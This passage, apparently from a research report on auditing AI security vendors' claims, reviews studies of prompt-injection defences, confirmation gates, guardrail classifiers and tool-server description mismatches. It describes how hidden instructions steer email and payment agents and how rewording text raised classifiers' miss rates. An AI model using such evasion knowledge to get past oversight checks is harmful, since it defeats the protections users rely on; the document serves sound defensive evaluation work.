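Many published effects are no larger than the five points that the random number alone can produce. The benchmark's own paper reports 39 effects for the three defences that Bounite and Iklassov studied. The median is 2.75 points, and 32 of the 39 are no larger than five. The models were different, so this doesn't show that any particular result is wrong. But if a vendor runs a test once with a guardrail and once without, a three-point drop in successful attacks is weak evidence that the guardrail works.

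Repeating the test helps if the tester uses the same tool orders with and without the defence. One defence seemed to lower the rate for Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points with one random seed and 1.8 with another. Over eight pairs of runs with matched orders, the rate was lower with the defence in every pair, by an average of 4.8 points, so the effect is small but almost certainly real.

Runs that crash are a worse problem, because many harnesses have no way to record them. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, a formatting error made the model's server reject all 400 requests, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0% each time. Partial failures are harder to notice. With one defence in place, the server for the Mistral-Nemo-12B model rejected between 64 and 71 of the 400 cases, and the benchmark counted every rejection as a failed attack. The attack success rate was 30.5% without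 the defence and 30.0% with it, so the defence appeared to make no difference. Among the 320 cases that ran properly every time, the defence raised the rate from 30.3% to 35.6%, making the agent easier to attack. Bounite and Iklassov recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases like these, and any score based on the results should exclude them.

Some defences reduce attacks partly by preventing the agent from acting. A warning placed around the user's task cut the attack rate for Mistral-Nemo-12B by about 26 points, the largest reduction in the study, but the share of cases in which the agent used a tool also fell, from 95% to 41%. Of the 110 attacks that the warning appeared to stop, 76 ended without the agent using any tool. The warning did do some good, since the attack rate also fell from 32.8% to 11.9% among cases in which the agent still used a tool. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same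 warning cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 50.5% to 17.0%. If Mossgate's vendor reports that the attack rate on an email assistant fell by 26 points, a buyer should ask how much the assistant's completion of ordinary email tasks fell too.

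## Checking what the design and code can guarantee

Suppose Mossgate's vendor adds a setting that removes the assistant's permission to make payments. With the setting on, no hidden instruction can make the assistant pay an invoice, because the bank refuses every request from it. To believe this, a buyer needs to check a few assumptions rather than run 1,000 test attacks: that the assistant has no other route to the money, that the bank applies the permission correctly, and that an attacker can't restore it.

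A high test score doesn't guarantee that Mossgate's classifier will stop every attack, because tests only sample the possible attacks. A restriction built into the system rules out a whole class of actions, as long as its assumptions hold. Claims that a product "prevents" or "guarantees" something therefore need evidence about how the product works as well as a test score.

### Two sets of defences that both scored zero

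*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) grades defences by where the verdict on an action comes from. At level 0, the verdict is the model's own statement, such as an assurance that the action is safe. At level 1 it comes from a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden words, and at level 2 from recorded facts, such as a log entry showing that the user approved a payment. Levels 3 and 4 are for restrictions that a system can enforce completely, for one property or for a whole domain. Level 5 would be complete protection against everything, which Yin considers impossible.

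Yin then built a small test environment around an assistant running on the language model DeepSeek-chat. The environment had 30 malicious scenarios, each with 12 versions of the attack, and 20 harmless tasks. An attack counted as successful only if it actually changed something, such as a ledger entry or a file.

One set of defences combined a keyword filter with a prompt warning the model to ignore instructions in outside content. The other combined a confirmation gate, which blocks high-risk actions unless the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, with limits on what an action may affect, such as a list of permitted recipients.

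| Defence | Level | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 20 of 20 |
| Warning prompt | 0 | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Keyword filter | 1 | 20.0% | 20 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate | 1–2 | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Limits on actions | 3 | 6.7% | 20 of 20 |
| Prompt and filter | – | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Gate and limits | – | 0% | 20 of 20 |

A vendor could advertise an attack success rate of zero for either the gate and limits or the prompt and filter. With the gate and limits, the model still proposed the harmful action in about half of the attacks, and the defences blocked it every time. With the prompt and filter, the model proposed the action in 23% of attacks but usually left out details needed to carry it out. The zero for the prompt and filter depends on how one model responds to a warning, so it could change with the next model update.

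Each zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 360 attacks reuse 30 scenarios. Zero successes in 30 independent attempts would rule out only success rates above about 10%.

A higher level doesn't mean fewer successful attacks, either. The limits on actions are at level 3, but on their own they let 6.7% of attacks through, because an action can be within the limits and still do harm. That share rose to 30% over seven rounds in which the attacker adapted. With the warning prompt, which is at level 0, the share stayed at zero throughout. Yin tried to break the prompt and failed, so it is still only a prediction that a stronger attack would succeed.

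Better evidence comes from the banking tasks in AgentDojo, where Yin ran 576 attacks against each set-up. The attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time without a defence, 1.9% with the prompt and filter, and 0.5% with the gate and limits. This time some attacks succeeded against every set-up, and the difference between the two combinations of defences (11 successes against three) falls just short of statistical significance.

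The contrast in usefulness also disappeared. The assistant completed 87.7% of its tasks with the prompt and filter and 86.6% with no defence, but only 79.7% with the gate and limits, partly because the gate refused payments to legitimate new payees. So the result of none out of 20 seems to reflect Yin's test setting more than warning prompts in general. In AgentDojo's other three groups of tasks, the gate and limits did not detectably reduce attacks.

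All three attacks that got past the gate and limits involved one type of action that the gate's rule didn't cover. Yin classes them as outside the conditions the defence was designed for. That is reasonable if those conditions were written down before the test. Otherwise a vendor could always defend the word "prevents" by declaring each failure out of scope. A coder would need the dated copy of the threat model to catch this.

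Yin also graded 22 published defences with the help of language models from a single family. Two of these raters gave the same grade to 20 of the 22. As Yin accepts, this agreement doesn't show that the grades are right, because no human rater took part and related models may share the same mistakes. Yin also devised the levels, built the test setting and wrote the defences.

### What a gate can enforce

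Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, approaches the question mathematically. The theory concerns a gate that allows or blocks each action before it happens, because nobody can take back a sent email or payment. Ray's example is an assistant with three rules:

- Never email personal data to anyone who isn't on the approved list.
- Never pay one recipient more than a set amount in a day.
- Send nothing after the user has revoked access.

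To enforce a rule exactly, the gate must stop every violation and leave every permitted action alone. Ray proves that this is possible only when each violation happens at a definite step that the gate can detect from the actions so far. The daily cap qualifies because the gate can add up past payments, although it needs a trusted clock. The revocation rule also qualifies. A rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment does not qualify, because the gate has no way to determine at the time of payment whether a confirmation will follow. It must either risk a violation or block a payment that might have been fine.

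A gate can also run without having any rules to enforce. Microsoft warns that this happens with its toolkit when the customer has loaded no policies. Ray proves that, for rule languages above a certain complexity, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever forbid anything. Languages limited to caps, quotas and similar rules avoid this problem. A buyer who reads "policy enforcement" should still ask to see an action that the policy blocks.

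The rule about personal data is harder to guarantee because a fallible classifier has to decide what counts as personal data, and catching more violations usually means more false alarms. A vendor can still guarantee an average miss rate, as long as future violations resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

This kind of guarantee can be worthless if the vendor has too few known violations. To promise a miss rate of at most 5%, the vendor scores a set of known violations, adds one to the number of violations, takes 5% of the total and rounds down. If the result is one, the threshold is the lowest score among the violations; if it is two, the threshold is the second lowest. With fewer than 19 violations, the result is zero and the gate has to block everything.

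Ray tried this with 23 AI classifiers and 35 attacks from AgentDojo, using half of the attacks to set each threshold. At the 5% target, all 23 gates blocked everything, so a vendor could truthfully write "guaranteed to miss no more than 5% of attacks" about a product that nobody could use. At 10%, one classifier, Google's Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

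Attackers also have no reason to make their attacks resemble the examples in the vendor's calibration set. When Ray changed the text that the classifiers read in one way, chosen in advance, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 classifiers tested. This change could not affect the spending cap, because the cap depends only on amounts and recipients.

Ray tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, a widely used guardrail. It flagged 85% of the violations in a set of actions Ray had compiled, with 9% false alarms, but only 54% of the AgentDojo attacks, with 10% false alarms. With 35 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the 54% runs from about 38% to 70%. These attacks were bare instructions, without the emails or web pages that would surround them in practice, so the result doesn't estimate how many attacks the guardrail would catch in an inbox. Meta built it to recognise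 harmful content, and an instruction to send money to the wrong account may contain nothing offensive.

Even a gate that stops most attacks may make the agent less useful. Ray ran an AgentDojo agent 949 times with and without a gate that used a small model as its classifier. The gate cut successful attacks from 45 to four, but it blocked 78% of the actions the agent attempted, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. On the office tasks, no attack had succeeded even without the gate, yet the gate blocked 85% of the agent's actions.

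Blocking can also change what the agent does next. In a second comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but five succeeded only with it. Documentation could fairly say that this gate "reduces successful attacks", but not that it "can only make your agent safer".

### Comparing the description with the code

Documentation can accurately say that a product "prevents" something only if the restriction exists in the product, so someone has to read the code. Researchers have automated much of this checking for tool servers, programs that give AI models extra abilities through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The model chooses tools by their descriptions, without seeing their code.

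In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 10,240 of these servers. Their software traces how functions in the code call one another, has a language model summarise what each chain of functions does, and looks for a matching statement in the server's documents. For 1,393 servers, or about 13%, the documents covered less than 80% of what the code could do. One server documented as read-only had a function for changing users' details. Another could place and cancel orders on a trading service, but this was missing from its documents.

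*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) exaggerates this result, citing it as showing that about 13% of servers contain undocumented high-risk operations. Li and colleagues say only that gaps of this size can enable such operations, and they describe three servers in detail. They do not report checking their software's accuracy.

Li and colleagues were looking for hidden functions, so they treated a mismatch as ignorable when a document promised a feature that the code lacked. Their study therefore doesn't measure overclaimed capabilities. Its results still matter here because an undocumented function can make a safety claim false. "Read-only" is a claim that a tool can't change data, and one undocumented function that does so makes it false. A coder who checks only whether the promised features exist will miss overclaims of this kind.

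*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts overclaims in tool descriptions. Its software, DCIChecker, found a mismatch between description and code in 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had a usable description. Overclaimed functions were the most common type, at 35% of the mismatches, or about 4% of the described tools. Some of these overclaims concerned safeguards. One tool for placing orders on a financial exchange was described as requiring the user's explicit approval, but the code submitted the order without asking. Another was described as running database queries "safely", but it ran whatever it received.

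DCIChecker prompts a language model to judge whether a tool's description matches its code, then prompts it separately to judge whether the two conflict. If the answers contradict each other, a further prompt settles the matter. To measure DCIChecker's accuracy, Shi and colleagues checked 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools had no mismatch, and five of the passed tools had one. The researchers report that 96% of DCIChecker's flags are correct and that it catches 97% of mismatches.

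The 97% is too high for the whole collection, where DCIChecker passed about eight tools for each one it flagged. If 2.5% of the 15,123 tools it passed have a mismatch, as in the sample, it missed about 380 mismatched tools and caught about 83% of the total. Because the sample included only five misses, anything from 68% to 92% is plausible. DCIChecker is still good enough to produce a list for human coders to check, but passing a product doesn't prove that its description is accurate.

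Shi and colleagues also rebuilt the software from the larger server study and tested it on 40 planted overclaims. It found 11, as expected, since it was designed to look for something else. DCIChecker found all 40. Planted overclaims may be easier to find than real ones, though, because a language model drafted them to fit the definition.

SkillProbe applies a similar comparison to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. It lists the resources that a skill's documents mention and the access that its code uses, then sorts each skill into one of four classes: the lists match, the documents declare more, the code does more, or each list includes something the other lacks. Declaring more access than the code uses isn't the same as overclaiming protection. A skill with matching lists could still overclaim, for example by falsely promising to ask before deleting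 a file.

Guo and colleagues report no error rate against human judgement. When they ran SkillProbe with eight different language models on the same 20 skills, the share marked "conditional", meaning that someone should look further, ranged from 5% to 45% across models. In their audit of 2,500 popular skills, SkillProbe approved 60% with minor findings and 10% with none, and did not approve the other 30%. Their headline result, that over 90% of these skills failed a rigorous audit, is therefore an overclaim by the definition used for safety tools.

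Unlike the other programs, ReAgent runs the code. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built it to check AI agents' research reports, not safety tools. It extracts each claim from a report, looks for the code that should support it, then reruns the experiment and compares the results. They tested it on 96 reports and their accompanying code, and human checkers confirmed a mismatch in 28 of them.

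ReAgent found 23 of the 28 mismatches by reading the code, but it also raised 16 false alarms, for an accuracy of 78%. A program that approved every report would have scored 71%. ReAgent's verdicts from rerunning experiments were right for 91% of the reports, and both verdicts were right for 71%.

In eight cases, rerunning the experiment reproduced the reported numbers even though the code didn't do what the report described. The same could happen with a guardrail. If Mossgate's vendor claimed that a new reasoning model catches the attacks, a tester might reproduce the 96% detection rate exactly even though every detection came from an old keyword list. That rate would be accurate, but buyers would be wrong about why it was high, and therefore about which new attacks the product might catch.

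### Which verbs need which evidence

Whether a verb like "prevents" is justified can depend on its object. "Prevents payments to accounts outside your list" can be justified because a gate can recognise those payments exactly, but "prevents prompt injection" cannot, because no fixed rule can tell every hidden instruction from ordinary text. Coders should therefore read the verb together with its object before they look for evidence.

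The table below is an untested proposal. It draws partly on Ray's advice that developers report the operating point, the data a gate has to trust, the assumptions behind any certificate, and whether blocking changes the agent's behaviour. The examples assume that Mossgate has the payment setting described above, and the figures for "reduces" and "withstood" are invented.

| Claim verb | Evidence it needs | A claim Mossgate could then make |
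|---|---|---|
| "detects", "flags" | Detection rate and false positive rate at one operating point, on named test material | "Flags 96% of attacks in English emails and 2% of ordinary emails" |
| "blocks" | The same rates, plus runs showing that a flagged action doesn't go ahead under the default settings | "Holds every email it flags until a person releases it" |
| "reduces" | Repeated runs of the same attacks with and without the tool, and the share of ordinary tasks completed in each | "Cut successful attacks from 30 to six in 200, with no fall in completed tasks" |
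| "withstood", "resists" | Results against attackers who adapt, with their number, time, access and attempts | "Two experts found no way past it in two days, on one email assistant" |
| "requires approval" | Code showing that the action can't run without a recorded approval, and attempts to run it without one | "Sends no attachment until you approve it in the app" |
| "read-only", "local" | Inspection of everything the code can change or send, including undocumented functions | "Reads your mail but has no permission to change or send it" |
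| "prevents", "cannot" | An enforced restriction on a named class of actions, its assumptions, inspection of the code, and tests of each route to the action | "With payments switched off at the bank, the assistant cannot pay anyone" |
| "guarantees" | For an exact rule, a proof and a check that the code matches it; for a rate, the calibration data, the assumptions and the false positive rate | "Guarantees that payments to one recipient stay under your daily cap, if the clock is correct" |
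| "safe", "secure" | No evidence is enough until the vendor names the harm, the attacker and the conditions | None; the vendor should use one of the verbs above |

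## Scoring the gap between claim and protection

A team that has coded a vendor's claims, tested the tool and inspected its design still needs a compact way to report how far the claims exceed the protection. The rating proposed here, which nobody has tested yet, has four parts: scope, performance, wording and evidence.

Suppose Mossgate's vendor releases a third version. The page and all the figures are again invented.

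> Mossgate 3 catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags only 2% of ordinary messages. It covers hidden instructions in email, hidden instructions on web pages, theft of customer records, tampered tools and unauthorised payments.

The vendor's evaluation report covers only the first two of these five threats. Mossgate caught 294 of the vendor's 300 attacks, which is where the 98% comes from. An independent laboratory then tries 240 new attacks, half in emails and half on web pages. With the threshold set so that it flags 2% of ordinary messages, Mossgate catches 168 of the new attacks.

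| Part | Formula or scale | Mossgate 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Claimed threats that someone has tested, divided by all claimed threats | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| Performance gap | Claimed detection rate minus measured detection rate, at the same operating point | 98 − 70 = 28 points |
| Wording | −1 for an underclaim, 0 for an accurate claim, then 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high) for an overclaim | 2 |
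| Evidence grade | A to D, for each threat | A for two threats, D for three |

The wording is a moderate overclaim because the page gives the test result but doesn't mention that nobody tested the other three threats.

The evidence grades are:

- A: outsiders tested or inspected the version on sale and published their method.
- B: the vendor tested it on public material, so outsiders can repeat the test.
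- C: the vendor tested it on material that it keeps private.
- D: coders found no evidence.

These grades resemble the three groups of evidence in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's paper about software that detects faked voices. The groups are internal tests, selected public datasets and independent leaderboards. According to the paper, only leaderboards let a buyer compare vendors on the same files under the same rules. The point is sound, although the vendor had just come first on a leaderboard and benefits from making it. A test earns an A only when testing can support the claim. Claims that a tool "prevents" or "guarantees" something also need an inspection of the design.

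Scope depends on what the vendor claims, so a narrow product doesn't lose marks for being narrow. Mossgate's vendor could raise its scope from 40% to 100% by deleting three threats from the page, and this would leave buyers better informed. Security testers already base their tests on vendors' claims. Under the draft *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) from AMTSO, an industry body of testers and vendors, testers match each test to the protection the product claims to give. The testing company NSS Labs likewise aligns its tests of AI security products to their publicly documented features.

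The vendor could also raise the figure by splitting a tested threat into several, so coders need a fixed list of threats. AMTSO groups attacks into five types. On that list, email and web pages are one type, stolen records and unauthorised payments are another, and tampered tools are a third. Mossgate's scope would then be one type out of three, or 33%.

Underclaims get negative values. If the page had claimed a 60% detection rate, the performance gap would be −10 points. Scope can't be negative, so coders should list any tested threats that the vendor doesn't mention. They shouldn't let an underclaim about one threat cancel an overclaim about another, because an underclaim about email doesn't help a buyer worried about payments.

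### Reading the performance gap

With only 240 attacks, the measured 70% is an estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate (0.70), n is the number of attacks (240) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives about 64% to 75%, so the gap is between 23 and 34 points.

Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that size. The interval for the vendor's own 294 out of 300 is about 96% to 99%, far from the laboratory's. More likely, the laboratory's attacks differed from the vendor's. The vendor may have reported its own test accurately, but its page gives the figure as 98% of "attacks", and a buyer will face attacks that weren't in that test.

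The gap in points can make the shortfall look smaller than it is. The estimated miss rate is 30%, which is 15 times the advertised 2% (12 to 18 times, using the interval). A buyer who trusts the advertised rate would expect 20 of 1,000 attacks to get past Mossgate, but the test estimate is about 300. A product that claimed to catch 60% of attacks and caught 32% would have the same 28-point gap, but its miss rate would be only 1.7 times the advertised one. Reports should give both the gap in points and the ratio of the miss rates.

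They should also give the gap for each threat. Suppose Mossgate caught 102 of the 120 attacks in emails (85%) and 66 of the 120 on web pages (55%). The gaps are then 13 and 43 points, and the overall gap of 28 points depends on the laboratory's decision to test equal numbers of each. If the laboratory had tested 200 emails and 40 web pages, the same product would have caught about 80% of the attacks, and the gap would have been 18 points.

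If a vendor publishes no false positive rate, testers can't match the operating point. They should then use the default settings, report both rates and mark the gap as unmatched.

### Why the parts shouldn't be added up

The page for Larchkey, another invented product, reads: "Larchkey may flag some hidden instructions in email. We have not measured how many." Suppose a comparison website gives each part of the rating up to three penalty points and adds them up. For the evidence part, it uses the best grade a product has earned.

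| Part | Mossgate 3 | Larchkey |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 2 (two of five threats tested) | 3 (none tested) |
| Performance gap | 2 (28 points) | 0 (none measured) |
| Wording | 2 (moderate overclaim) | 0 (no overclaim) |
| Evidence | 0 (independent test) | 3 (none) |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

The total of six doesn't help buyers of either tool. Mossgate's vendor makes a grand claim with partial evidence, so a buyer should expect many more attacks to get through than the page suggests and should assume nothing about payments. Larchkey's vendor makes a modest claim that is true but gives no evidence for it, so a buyer needs to run a trial.

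The website also had to make up a number for Larchkey's performance gap, because nobody has measured it. Entering zero treats an untested product as if it had passed, but entering three would raise Larchkey's total to nine, well above Mossgate's, even though Larchkey's vendor has promised almost nothing.

Real scoring schemes can produce the same kind of tie. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a testing company's plan for comparing AI guardrails, awards 100% when a product blocks and logs an attack, 75% when it only blocks, 25% when it only logs, and nothing when it does neither. A product that logs every attack but blocks none would score 25%, giving investigators a full record but stopping nothing. A product that blocks and logs a quarter of the attacks and misses the rest would get the same score, though it would leave no record of the attacks it missed.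 SecureIQLab does at least score security separately from ease of operation.

### How weights change a ranking

Weights add another problem, which is clear in a rating of frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Each group made up 25% of the total. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%.

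The table shows how the top five changes as the weight on governance varies and the other three groups share the remaining weight equally. The outer columns are recalculated from the published group scores.

| Company | Governance 0% | Governance 25% (published) | Governance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29% | 34% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| G42 | 20% | 24% | 29% |
| Meta | 23% | 21% | 19% |
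| Google DeepMind | 23% | 20% | 18% |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic once governance counts for less than about 19%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, drops from third to fifth if governance counts for nothing. If governance counts for half, Google DeepMind falls from fifth to eighth, and Microsoft, which isn't in the table, climbs to fourth.

SaferAI, the organisation behind the rating, helped to write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. G42's third place depends on the rating's equal weights, which a reader can't tell from the totals alone. Equal weights are the obvious default, and nothing suggests that SaferAI chose them to help G42.

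The method of averaging can change the order even if the weights stay the same. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a ranking of countries, points out that an ordinary average lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. A geometric mean, which here multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises weak areas more heavily. On the published figures, it puts OpenAI first with 33.0 and Anthropic second with 32.4. In the index's own checks, switching to geometric means changed the country rankings more than any other choice.

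Some conclusions hold under any weights. Either Anthropic or OpenAI beats each of the other ten companies in all four groups, so no weighting could put a third company first. Other rankings depend much more on the weights. Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), in *Rank-optimal weighting*, found that 19 of the 36 countries in the OECD's Better Life Index could come first under some set of weights. Many countries reach their best rank when their weak areas get no weight, and a guardrail vendor's marketing team could easily choose weights the same way.

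The choice of what to score can matter even more. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to having scored only the commitments in each framework, whereas other ratings also count things like safety research.

A survey of guardrails should therefore publish the four parts separately. Anyone who insists on a ranking should also publish the best and worst rank each product could get under other plausible weights.

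### Validating the rating

A validation study could use the survey sample of 40 products proposed earlier. Two separately trained teams would code the same saved pages, so the study could measure agreement between teams as well as within them.

The framework rating shows why coders need to score independently. One researcher scored three of the four groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so outsiders can challenge any of them. But the reviewers had seen the first scores, so, as with the AI Agent Index, the process can't show how often two people scoring independently would agree.

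Coders should also work without knowing the vendor, as far as possible. Yin had raters judge security defences from packs that described only how each defence works. For landing pages, an assistant could remove the names and logos, though coders may still recognise a famous slogan. After coding each page, they should guess the vendor so the team can check whether they scored the vendors they recognised more leniently. A separate coder should grade the evidence, because grading a test's independence requires knowing who ran it.

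The study should report coder agreement for each of the four parts, with kappa and the raw counts. Coders will probably agree more often on scope and evidence than on wording, and a single combined figure would hide this. The teams should decide in advance how low agreement on wording can fall before they rewrite the scale. Machine-produced scores would need the same checks.

Yin points out that agreement on the codes shows that the categories are usable, not that they are right. A better test is whether the codes predict performance gaps. The teams would lock their codes for scope, wording and evidence, wait for new independent tests, and then check whether products with worse codes have larger gaps. They have to leave the performance code out of the prediction because it is itself based on test results.

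Forty products may be too few to show that the codes predict anything. If the observed correlation were 0.3, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.56, so the study couldn't rule out a correlation of zero. The teams should also publish every prediction, including the ones that fail. Yin wrote down 16 predictions before looking at the results but reports only 12.

Vendors need a chance to reply before publication. Under the AMTSO standard for anti-malware tests, vendors can comment on the test plan beforehand and on the test afterwards, and AMTSO posts their comments publicly. Every vendor has to get the same chance. In one review, AMTSO faulted a tester for not notifying all the vendors and for not making clear which ones had been able to dispute the results.

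Vendors' replies can correct errors in a test without changing its overall results. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes a test of 21 vendors' products on about 38,000 malicious files. Nine vendors gave feedback, and AV-Comparatives accepted 25 of the 38 disputes it received, but the rankings stayed the same.

A survey of overclaiming should let vendors dispute their results, but it should also limit withdrawals and disclose them, or the worst results could go unnoticed. SecureIQLab gives vendors two weeks to dispute their results, and they can ask to withdraw at any point until the dispute phase ends. It accepts only three reasons for withdrawing, such as that the product isn't generally available yet, and lists a product withdrawn after testing as "Tested, not published".

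The last part of the study is to code the documents again after they are updated. xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' assessment, so the team rescored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies for consistency. Anthropic released a new version of its policy after the assessment had closed, so its 34% score applies to an earlier version.

A guardrail's performance can change even if the vendor changes neither the page nor the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines guardrails that keep a fixed threshold while the AI model underneath them changes, and divides the false positive rate after the update by the rate before it. With a ratio of three, Mossgate would flag 6% of ordinary messages instead of 2%, and the laboratory's 70% would no longer describe the product at its advertised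 setting.

### Objections from vendors

Vendors often argue that their product is one layer of several. If Mossgate misses an attack, the assistant's own model may ignore the hidden instruction, or the bank may refuse the payment. Suppose the assistant ignored 60 of the 72 attacks that Mossgate missed. Only 12 of the 240 attacks, or 5%, would then succeed, and the buyer would be much safer than if Mossgate, which caught 70%, were the only protection.

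Testers can account for this by reporting the attack success rate for the whole system with and without Mossgate. But the performance gap remains 28 points, because the page says that Mossgate catches 98% of attacks, and Mossgate didn't catch the ones that the assistant ignored. AMTSO makes the same distinction. It credits a product for stopping the harm at any point in the chain, but testers record a refusal by the model separately unless the product caused it.

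Separating a guardrail's refusals from those of the model behind it can greatly change the result. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted both in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. One guardrail produced 0% of the protected system's refusals in one setting, 41% to 45% in another and 99% in a third. The 99% could not occur in real use, because the test software gave the guardrail information that it wouldn't normally have. In another comparison, two protected systems refused 100 and 91 out of 100 harmful requests. The guardrail produced 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second.

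Zhang and colleagues note that a system may be safe even if its guardrail contributes nothing. Calling such a system safe would be an overclaim only if the guardrail were credited for the safety.

Vendors have also complained for years that testers configure their products badly, and the complaint can be fair. In *Independent testing isn't perfect but it still helps make security products better* (2017), the security company Sophos backed AMTSO's objection to comparisons in which testers turn off some of a product's features. SecureIQLab starts with each vendor's recommended settings, discloses any departure from them and allows limited retests when a vendor proves a configuration error.

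The rating can handle this objection well. If the page specifies a setting for a claim, testers should use it. Otherwise the default is the fair test, because a buyer who trusts the page will run it. Testers can also publish a second result with the vendor's preferred settings. If Mossgate caught 82% with those settings, its gap would be 16 points, compared with 28 by default, and readers would need the false positive rate for both results. Sophos also wants published reports to name the configurations and include vendors' statements, which would help readers judge any remaining dispute.

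The hardest objection to accommodate is that attacks keep changing, so any score soon goes out of date. On one leaderboard for deepfake detectors, first place changed three times in five releases, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Outdated attacks can also inflate a vendor's score. AMTSO warns that an update to the AI model can disable an attack before the security product acts, and suggests checking that the attacks still work before and after a test.

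Testers can date each score, name the version and repeat the test, but neither they nor the vendor can measure protection against attacks that nobody has invented yet. If a tester's score of 70% is too old to trust after six months, the vendor's undated claim of 98% on its landing page shouldn't be trusted either.

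## Using language models to find overclaims

Vendors rewrite their pages without notice, so a survey team would have to code the same 40 products repeatedly. Language models can read those pages much faster than trained coders, but a vendor's exaggerations can sway them, and they can report reading documents they never opened. Researchers have measured both faults.

### Four steps

According to its landing page, Mossgate 2 protects assistants "built on any model, in any language". An automated coder would handle this claim in four steps.

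1. Extract the claims. There are two here, one about models and one about languages.
2. Retrieve the evidence. The evaluation report covers one model and only English text, and page 19 of the manual says that the vendor has not tested other languages.
3. Judge whether the wording exceeds the evidence. Both claims do.
4. Explain the judgement by pointing to the passages behind it, so that a person can check them.

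Mistakes in the second step are the hardest to notice, because a model that misses page 19 can still give a plausible verdict. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) describes a useful precaution, in which one pass searches each source only for anything that weighs against the claim and grades it from 1 to 5, while a separate process collects the support. A hard limit that the claim leaves out gets a 4, so a limit like "English only" would be hard to overlook.

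For the third step, *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) provides a prompt with five labels: supported, overstated, contradicted, interpretation and not covered. "Overstated" and "contradicted" correspond to confirmed overclaims, and "not covered" to unverified claims. The prompt also includes an instruction not to count authors repeating their own opinion as evidence for it. This matters because a vendor can put "stops prompt injection" on the landing page, in the README and in the manual without testing anything.

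The model needs all the documents, not just the most prominent one. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used one model to rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion section, which a model given only abstracts would not see.

### A score for overstatement

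*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automated all four steps for research papers. It used 872 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, selecting only those whose peer reviewers had all given the same overall score. A panel of eight language models picked out 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions. The models then searched the rest of each paper for supporting text, tables and figures, and a majority vote decided what counted as support. The models identified sentences by number instead of copying them, to reduce the risk of invented quotations. In spot checks, they were right on over 98% of 200 sentences and over 91% of 100 claim-evidence pairs.

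Each claim then got an overstatement score from 0, for wording that the evidence fully supports, to 1, for a clear overstatement. The score isn't the probability that the claim is false, since a true claim can score high if the paper doesn't contain the evidence for it.

The models scored each claim from the paper alone, then again with each peer review added, since reviewers often point out weak evidence or overly broad conclusions. For the test papers, the reference score is the average of all these ratings. Adding a review raised the score by only 0.028 on average; 51% of scores rose and 33% fell. It also increased agreement between the models' scores. Landing pages have no peer reviews, but a survey team could try giving the model independent test reports instead.

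Two people with doctoral-level expertise rated 30 of the claims on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha between their ratings and the automated scores was 0.62. That is promising, but 30 claims are too few to show which kinds of overstatement the models miss.

James and colleagues also trained smaller models to reproduce the panel's scores. On a measure that equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical, training raised one model from 0.32 to 0.58, while the best untrained models reached 0.49. The trained model's average error was about 0.15, so a claim with a reference score of 0.4 might well receive a score of 0.25 or 0.55. The reference scores came from other language models, so the 0.58 measures agreement with the panel, not with people.

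In a case study, the researchers kept a paper's evidence fixed and reworded one of its claims. The version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper had experiments but no proof, while the one that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. Lowering the score for a hedge is reasonable for a research paper, but a model that codes guardrail pages would need instructions to ignore general hedges, in line with the severity levels proposed earlier.

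James and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as grounds for rejecting a paper.

### Separating style from content

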